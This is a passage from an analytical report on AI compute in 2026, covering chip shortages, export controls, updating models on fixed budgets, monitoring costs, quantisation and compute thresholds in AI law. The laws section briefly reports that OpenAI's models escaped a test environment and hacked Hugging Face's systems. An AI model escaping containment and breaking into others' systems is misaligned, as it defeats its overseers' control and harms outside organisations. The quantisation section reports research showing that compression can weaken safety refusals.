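These deals show that a fast-growing AI company could borrow very large sums in 2026, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen in a bad year. Broadcom and Google both profit when Anthropic expands, so they had reasons to take on risks that other guarantors might refuse. The lenders also expected Anthropic's revenue to keep rising. By November, its purchase and lease commitments had reached $895.4 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses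 $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Finance may not be the tightest limit now, but it could quickly become so if revenue growth slowed.

### Demand for tokens

Chip scarcity also depends on demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world could produce if every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Those chips made up about 40% of world capacity.

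The number of tokens the chips can produce depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it replies. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, the figure falls to 6 billion. With 128,000, it falls to 500 million, because the chips spend much more time processing the text and moving their record of it in and out of memory.

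Epoch AI estimates that demand could reach 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Total use has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 2.9 each year. If supply started at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would catch up in about 20 months from a starting point of 1 billion, or in less than five months from 4 billion.

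These estimates are rough because the tenfold growth comes from counts of all tokens at Google and across the industry, and prices and model sizes changed over the same period. Some of the growth may be tokens from small models, which take little capacity. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He argues that sudden demand from a single use, software development, caused it in the first half of 2026, and that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. Both views are compatible with a serious shortage in 2026, but they differ on how long it will last.

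### What developers did in 2026

Hourly chip rental cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year. This matters little to a small user. The freight company from the earlier example, which rents an H100 for 30 hours a quarter, would pay roughly $59 to $117 instead of $45 to $90. But it might have more trouble finding a chip when it needs one. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that shortages already affect how ordinary firms buy cloud capacity and plan new projects.

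Short-term compute adds a large cost for a frontier developer. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic needed the chips because customer demand grew before the cheaper capacity was available. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. At 48%, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less, enough to turn its operating loss of $567 million into a profit. A $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the return to an operating loss.

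One of Anthropic's deals gives an idea of what a developer will pay to get computing capacity quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, about twice the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed. The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

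SpaceX chose to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI laboratory. Colossus 1 held about half of the capacity the laboratory had used at the end of 2025. SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the time, so it had not given up on training its own models.

Developers also limited customers' use. Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth. OpenAI dropped its video-generation model, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the shortage persists even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion during the year. Lower computing prices have not helped much, because people respond by using more.

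Every chip that serves a customer is unavailable for research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company could earn billions of dollars more by serving customers with the compute its own employees use, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* (2026). Anthropic seems to have protected its research, since it limited customers' usage at peak hours during the first half of 2026, when most of its compute spending went to R&D.

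Delays to training are harder to see from outside, since developers seldom announce when they plan to start a run. A developer that moved half of a run's chips to customer use would need about twice as long to finish the run. It could instead keep those chips on the run and postpone experiments, which would delay a later model.

### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls are the main natural experiment on how a compute shortage affects progress. Since October 2022, the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. It has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make advanced chips.

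Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

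Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. If Huawei used only high-bandwidth memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's whole usable supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. That estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in all, only slightly more than OpenAI used by itself.

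Large Chinese sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its equipment with 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about two-thirds more than a server with H100s needs per chip. Chinese chips also come with software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

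Chinese companies have found several ways to manage with less computing capacity. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It also compresses its record of earlier text. This takes about four times as much arithmetic in the attention step but greatly reduces the movement of data to and from memory, and that movement is usually what slows a model down when it generates text. Huawei probably puts cheaper, slower memory in the version of its chip for reading prompts, and saves scarce high-bandwidth memory for the version that generates answers. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have started to power some training.

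With these methods, Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It scored about as well as GPT-5 had the previous August. In October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

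Having less compute would, by itself, produce a gap of roughly this size. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with equally good methods but a fifth of the leaders' training compute would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth would be about nine months behind. But the match could easily be a coincidence, since Chinese developers differ from American ones in many other ways.

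China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without export controls. Poor software also wastes some of the compute they have. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models, which narrows the gap. Ahmed cites export controls and a crackdown on such training as reasons they may fall further behind.

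Not all of their efficiency is a response to the controls, either. DeepSeek's founder also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that was already among China's largest in 2019. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that such trading firms often run their own data centres, and attributes DeepSeek's success partly to this background.

The age of the best model also doesn't fully measure how much a shortage harms a developer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that a country with far more compute can run far more AI workers, even if its rival's models are equally good. A Chinese developer might build a model as good as an American one but be unable to offer it to as many customers or run as many copies of it for research.

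A large change in export controls would provide better evidence. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If exports on that scale went ahead and the gap between models closed quickly, compute would look like the main cause of the gap. If the gap hardly changed, money, software and skills would look more important.

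### A forecast of slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute grew at a steady rate.

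Their model has two equations. The first relates the time horizon Y to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is an unspecified function. The second describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is compute for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for methods proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles when the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Methods then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

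If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

When effective compute rises by 1%, the time horizon rises by γ percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute grows fourfold each year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did in practice. If compute only doubles each year, which is half as much growth on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

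One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth in compute slows.

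The forecast requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the methods stay nearly the same while compute varies. A single value of γ fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. When they allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the delays became much longer, and the date for week-long tasks moved back seven years instead of two.

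The assumption about experiments matters more, because the second equation lets methods improve only through experiment compute. Extra research labour therefore adds nothing, whether it comes from people or AI, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing at its usual rate, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version still leaves out a rapid increase in AI labour, which could overturn the forecast.

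METR's later assessment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the model, because progress there sped up more than training compute could explain. The model could still be right if, as Tadepalli suspects, the company greatly increased its compute for experiments.

The predicted delay also depends on how soon AI would otherwise reach each goal. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI would need until 2029 to complete month-long tasks half the time. If it doubles every four months, the fastest rate in METR's range, AI would get there around the end of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.

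## Keeping a deployed system current on a fixed computing budget

An organisation that doesn't want a more capable AI system still needs compute to keep its current one working. Laws and customs forms change, and users ask about events that happened after training. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) studies deepfake detectors, which face especially fast change. A detector learns to spot images from known generators, so its accuracy can drop whenever a new generator comes out.

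Correcting a fault can break something else, so the organisation has to test the system again after each change. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision to retrain as a trade-off between the resources retraining uses and the losses from an ageing model's mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 notes only that improvement can need different resources. The compute an update takes depends mainly on the method.

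### Four ways to update a model

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that a year later its developer has 300 billion tokens of new text.

The developer could retrain from scratch on the old and new text together, which would take 6 × (10^11) × (1.53 × 10^13) = 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 27 days on 10,000 H100s. Nearly all of that compute would repeat earlier work.

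Continued training starts from the existing parameters and uses only the new text. It takes 6 × (10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2% of the original run. The same chips would finish in less than 13 hours, at a rental cost of about $190,000 to $380,000. This approach risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new. If a quarter of the text is old, the developer has to process 400 billion tokens to cover the 300 billion new ones.

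The developer could also freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This mainly saves memory. Training all the parameters would take about 1,600 gigabytes, which fills at least 20 H100s. The frozen parameters take up only 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s, though training also needs some working space. LoRA reduces the arithmetic by a third at most, because every token still passes forwards and backwards through the whole model. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA could match full training but saved no measurable time.

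Finally, the developer can leave the model unchanged and supply new information at the time of use. A search system finds relevant documents and adds them to each request. Edits to a document take effect at once, but every request takes more compute. Adding 2,000 tokens takes 2 × (10^11) × 2,000 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the added tokens in 450 million requests use as much compute as continued training without replay. A company with 10,000 requests a day would take more than 120 years to reach that number, while a service with 100 million a day would take less than five days.

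| Method | Compute | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 102% |
| Continued training, new text only | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2% |
| Continued training, one quarter old text | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7% |
| Continued training, half old text | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4% |
| LoRA, new text only | at least 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3% |
| Documents added to each request | 4 × 10^14 FLOP per request | depends on use |

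Supplying a model with documents doesn't fully replace training it. Öncel and colleagues cite a benchmark of questions from daily news, on which models did worse on questions about recent events even when they could look up articles.

The freight company from the earlier example, which rents an H100 every quarter, could use LoRA to retrain on its own cards instead. The customs forms would then never leave the building. The frozen model takes up 6 of a card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and one card can process the day's pages while the other trains. But a training run that takes six hours on the H100 would take about a week, and trying five settings would take more than a month.

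### What experiments on fixed budgets found

Early research on continual learning mostly limited how much old data a method could store, not how much compute it could use. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead let every method keep all the old images but allowed only 100 or 400 training steps for each new batch of data. None of the specialised methods they tested beat a simple baseline that drew training images at random from everything seen so far. The gap widened as the budget shrank, because many of the methods used part of the budget for extra calculations.

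Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 2.9 billion from each later month. They compared it with new models trained from scratch roughly every two years.

The table shows each method's average loss relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better.

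| Method | Total tokens | Loss on older months | Loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Penalty for changing the model's outputs (LwF) | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Penalty for changing important parameters (EWC) | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Replay, half old data, with smaller training steps over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
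| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Using half the budget to replay older text nearly matched periodic retraining on older months and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less compute. The two penalty methods were much worse at preventing forgetting, even though the budget counted only tokens and ignored their extra calculations. Splitting the budget equally among all months worked badly for new text, which gets only 1% of the budget by the hundredth month.

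Replay made the models worse on some fast-changing subjects. With the programming library PyTorch, for example, it gave too much weight to web pages from before the library's release. Models retrained from scratch also still scored slightly higher on a set of general tests.

Replaying old data during training seems to justify the extra compute in small amounts, but often not in large ones. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models with up to 6 billion parameters on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens for each. Using 25% old text improved results more than using the same compute for a larger model, but using 50% did not. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), plain fine-tuning on a series of eight tasks took 137 minutes, and replay took 315 to 449 minutes. The 449-minute version scored no better than one that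 took 351 minutes.

*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compared runs with and without replay, giving both about the same total amount of training, to check whether replay helps only by adding training. A Mistral model scored 94 percentage points higher on old material with 10% old data than without replay. The effect was much smaller in two other models, and the statistical tests did not confirm it.

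On a fixed budget, each subject also gets less replay as the number of subjects grows. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model in five stages and allowed seven replay steps per stage, shared among all earlier subjects. Over the whole run, logic got 16 steps and safety got one. Every version of this shared replay ended 0.9 to 2.0 points below a model trained without replay but with a recovery stage at the end, which took almost the same total training. Giving each subject its own seven steps did better, but took about 25% more training than the recovery method. A company that updates its model repeatedly must therefore either keep increasing its budget for old material or decide which abilities to protect first.

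Newer methods try to use replay more selectively. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adapted a model to German and found that fixed replay needed up to 2.27 times the training budget, yet didn't consistently balance learning and forgetting better than an adaptive method. But *DuoCL* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that simple replay remains hard to beat when compute is scarce.

Updates may need less data than the 300 billion tokens in the example. Öncel and colleagues continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages newer than the models' original training data. Six billion carefully selected tokens did about as well as 40 billion tokens from a broader selection. In the two models they tracked, performance levelled off in the first third of training.

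Five of the six models also improved on older events. A likely reason is that 60% to 70% of the addresses in the new web collections had appeared in earlier ones, so the new data already included some replay. A company that trains only on its own new documents would not have this advantage.

Average scores also don't show many of the changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about new events, one model went from wrong to right on 25% and from right to wrong on 13%. Lucky guesses account for some of these changes. But across 191 comparisons, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained, so even a successful update needs testing.

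### When to retrain

An organisation with a limited budget must also choose when to retrain. Dasari (2026) simulated this choice in *When to Retrain*, using 3,933 runs with simple classifiers. Each classifier could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times while the data changed, and the old version stayed in use until the new one was ready. One policy retrained on a schedule, another when recent errors passed a limit, and a third when a statistical test detected a change.

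Retraining on a schedule usually worked better than retraining in response to alarms. On artificial data, the schedule did better by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points after a sudden or gradual change. With the error limit, random noise triggered most of the allowed retrains before the real change, and the statistical test missed gradual changes. Alarms did better only when the data alternated between two patterns.

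Delay can also waste a budget. If 20 retrains are spread evenly over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If training and installing a new version takes 520 steps, the next retrain comes due before the last one has finished, so the system skips it. Only about half of the 20 retrains happen, and users encounter old errors for longer.

Classifiers that also learned from each example as it arrived gained nothing of practical importance from full retraining. That result depends on having the right answer immediately, which is rare. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The effect of delay is more general and can occur in any organisation that can run only one retraining job at a time.

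### Retesting and monitoring

Testing does not get cheaper when an update gets smaller. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a leaderboard that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 test runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, or about $4,400 per model for a single round. One round is often not enough because agents are inconsistent. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times. Eight rounds would cost about $36,000 per model.

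This is small compared with the $190,000 or more for the 300-billion-token update. But a 6-billion-token update to the same model would cost only about $3,800 to $7,600, so testing it thoroughly would cost five to nine times as much as making it. An organisation that budgets only for training may not have enough money to test frequent updates, even if it can afford to make them.

Researchers have cut the compute needed to run older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Lowering the token limit also reduces compute, but it is riskier because, as AISI found, low limits can understate what a model can do. The Information reports that researchers now also face evaluations that last hours or days, because the models work that long on a task.

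A company can also free up compute by monitoring less. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the service itself, as OpenAI has estimated, a company with 120 chips can use 100 for customers and 20 for monitoring. Checking only a tenth of the traffic would let it serve about 18% more customers, but it would then need ten times as much traffic, on average, to catch the same rare fault.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, though the report doesn't measure how often this happens. According to the report, drift is also hard to detect without correct answers for comparison, and these are often late, expensive or missing. The freight company gets correct answers at little extra cost because its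 staff already correct pages, but a company whose chatbot gives advice may never find out which answers were wrong.

Slower updating can make a system safer if the organisation uses the time to test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks with a new model, and that they share access, which limits how many tests they can run. Fewer releases would give them more time with each one, and would cause fewer of the right-to-wrong changes that Öncel and colleagues counted. The case for slower updating is weaker when a fault is already harming users. A developer can often fix an urgent fault with a filter or a corrected document, and change the model itself on a slower schedule.

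### Compressed models and small devices

When memory is limited, organisations often quantise a model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 shrinks a 3-billion-parameter model from 6 gigabytes to 1.5, small enough for many phones. The quantised model usually writes almost as well, but it may behave differently in other ways.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In the worst case, the main quality score rose by 8 points, so a company that checked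 only quality would have approved that version.

Milder compression was much safer in this experiment. Versions with roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points. Another 4-bit format also stayed within that range, so the compression method matters as well as the number of bits. AI judges scored the responses. Compression may affect larger models less.

Compression can affect other behaviour too. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), 6% to 21% of test items that had shown no bias showed it after compression to 3 bits. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantisation restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had removed from a model. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more, and that moderate 4-bit compression can preserve or improve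 its trustworthiness. Since the direction of the effect is hard to predict, the organisation needs to test the version that users will run.

Retraining a model on a small device is harder than running it because retraining takes more memory and power. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP. A phone running at 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s and 5 watts would need more than three hours and about 17 watt-hours, roughly a full battery charge.

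Most devices wait for their maker to send a new version. In federated learning, many devices instead train the model on their own data and share only the changes to it. *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (2025) found that performance fell when the devices had less compute. Some simple methods still gave satisfactory results, and more elaborate ones did better only with plenty of compute.

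### Retired models and rented ones

Keeping an old model available takes capacity even if few people use it. At 16 bits per parameter, each running copy of the 100-billion-parameter model occupies at least three H100s, even when it receives no requests. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models available "scales roughly linearly" with their number.

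According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new releases. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to the model began to fail on 30 November. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired exactly a year after its release. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of every model it releases, but this doesn't help a business whose software still depends on a retired model. The company did keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after its official retirement.

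An organisation that rents a model avoids the cost of training updates, but its supplier decides when the model changes. The organisation must then test the replacement on its own tasks within the notice period, even if the old version met its needs. It may also have to change the software around the model. For example, newer Claude models reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, so a customer that relied on it has to find another way to get consistent results.

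An organisation that rents a model also depends from day to day on its supplier's spare capacity, since a supplier short of chips may cut quotas at busy hours, as Anthropic did in 2026. A second supplier offers some protection if the organisation keeps testing the second model as well. An open-weight model offers more, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the organisation already has. But the organisation must then itself find the chips to run the model and pay for every update and test.

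## Why laws use training compute to decide which models get scrutiny

AI laws set compute thresholds, and a developer whose training run passes one takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. Most organisations that update or rent a model will never reach these thresholds. Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but that would be expensive to do for every model and impossible for one that does not exist yet.

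### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on scaling laws. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if misused. People also use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more.

A compute threshold is also hard to evade. A developer can stay below it by using less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Compute is also practical to regulate because, as described earlier, a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can confirm it.

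Finally, large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares small developers. At the prices and utilisation in the earlier example, 10^25 FLOP costs about $10.5 million to $21 million in chip rental, and 10^26 costs ten times as much. A university laboratory won't cross either threshold by accident, and a company that can afford such a run can usually afford to test the resulting model.

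Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk. They think crossing a compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and make the developer study its risks. Tests of the model, rather than its compute, should then determine which safeguards it needs. A law could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

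A threshold used this way does limited damage when it catches a harmless model, because the developer only has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the tests that would have revealed the danger may never happen.

The first major rule of this kind was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share safety test results, and report how they protected the models from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

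### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that offers the model, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

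A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Act already combines compute with other measures, although only the compute test applies automatically.

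In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to apply these rules. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Providers of the less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and summarising the training data. Providers may estimate training compute if, in their best judgement, the estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

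California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

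| Rule | Compute | Other condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | generates language, images or video | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | none | notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 53, frontier developers | 10^26 operations | none | a public report with each new frontier model, incident reports |
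| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million | also a public safety framework, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million | a public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

A developer whose model passes the compute threshold does not have to report every accident. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is separate from the compute threshold and depends mostly on harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so lowering the 10^26 line would not have made the break-in reportable.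 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two newly signed laws that add to the state's earlier rules, one on organisations that independently assess AI models and one on a state registry of AI auditors. It also presents recommendations that are not yet law, including baseline standards for all AI companies, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

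On 7 December, state legislators introduced several bills, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB* as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Congress could block much of this legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

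### A model near the European threshold

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. That is 10^24 FLOP below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a gap equal to 11% of the pretraining compute. Whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on how much further training it gets and which compute the law counts.

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because later stages used little compute at the time, scaling laws describe pretraining, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute.

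In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on every token it generates, each token takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP. The model then reaches the threshold after 1.25 trillion tokens, or 125 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

| Compute added after pretraining | Total | Above 10^25? |
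|---|---|---|
| 1%, the usual amount in 2024 | 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP | no |
| 14%, the most Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP | yes |
| 20%, as for DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP | yes |

At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the last 10^24 FLOP would take 1.4 million to 5.6 million H100-hours, compared with 6.3 million for all of pretraining. The developer could hardly overlook a job that large. It would probably know before pretraining that the finished model would pass the threshold, and would have to notify the Commission then.

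An honest estimate can still put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With a 30% margin of error, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

Updates also add to the total, because the guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Suppose the developer skips reinforcement learning and each year trains the model on 300 billion new tokens and 300 billion old ones. Each update adds 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the third takes the model past the 10^25 threshold. Retraining from scratch every year would use about 26 times as much compute as the updates. But each retraining would start a new model with its own count, so all three models would stay below the threshold and attract less scrutiny.

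A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, the modifying company becomes a provider itself if it used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the example model, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the freight company's 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier example was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, its threshold is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The quarterly retraining run uses about a nine-thousandth of that.

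### What the count leaves out

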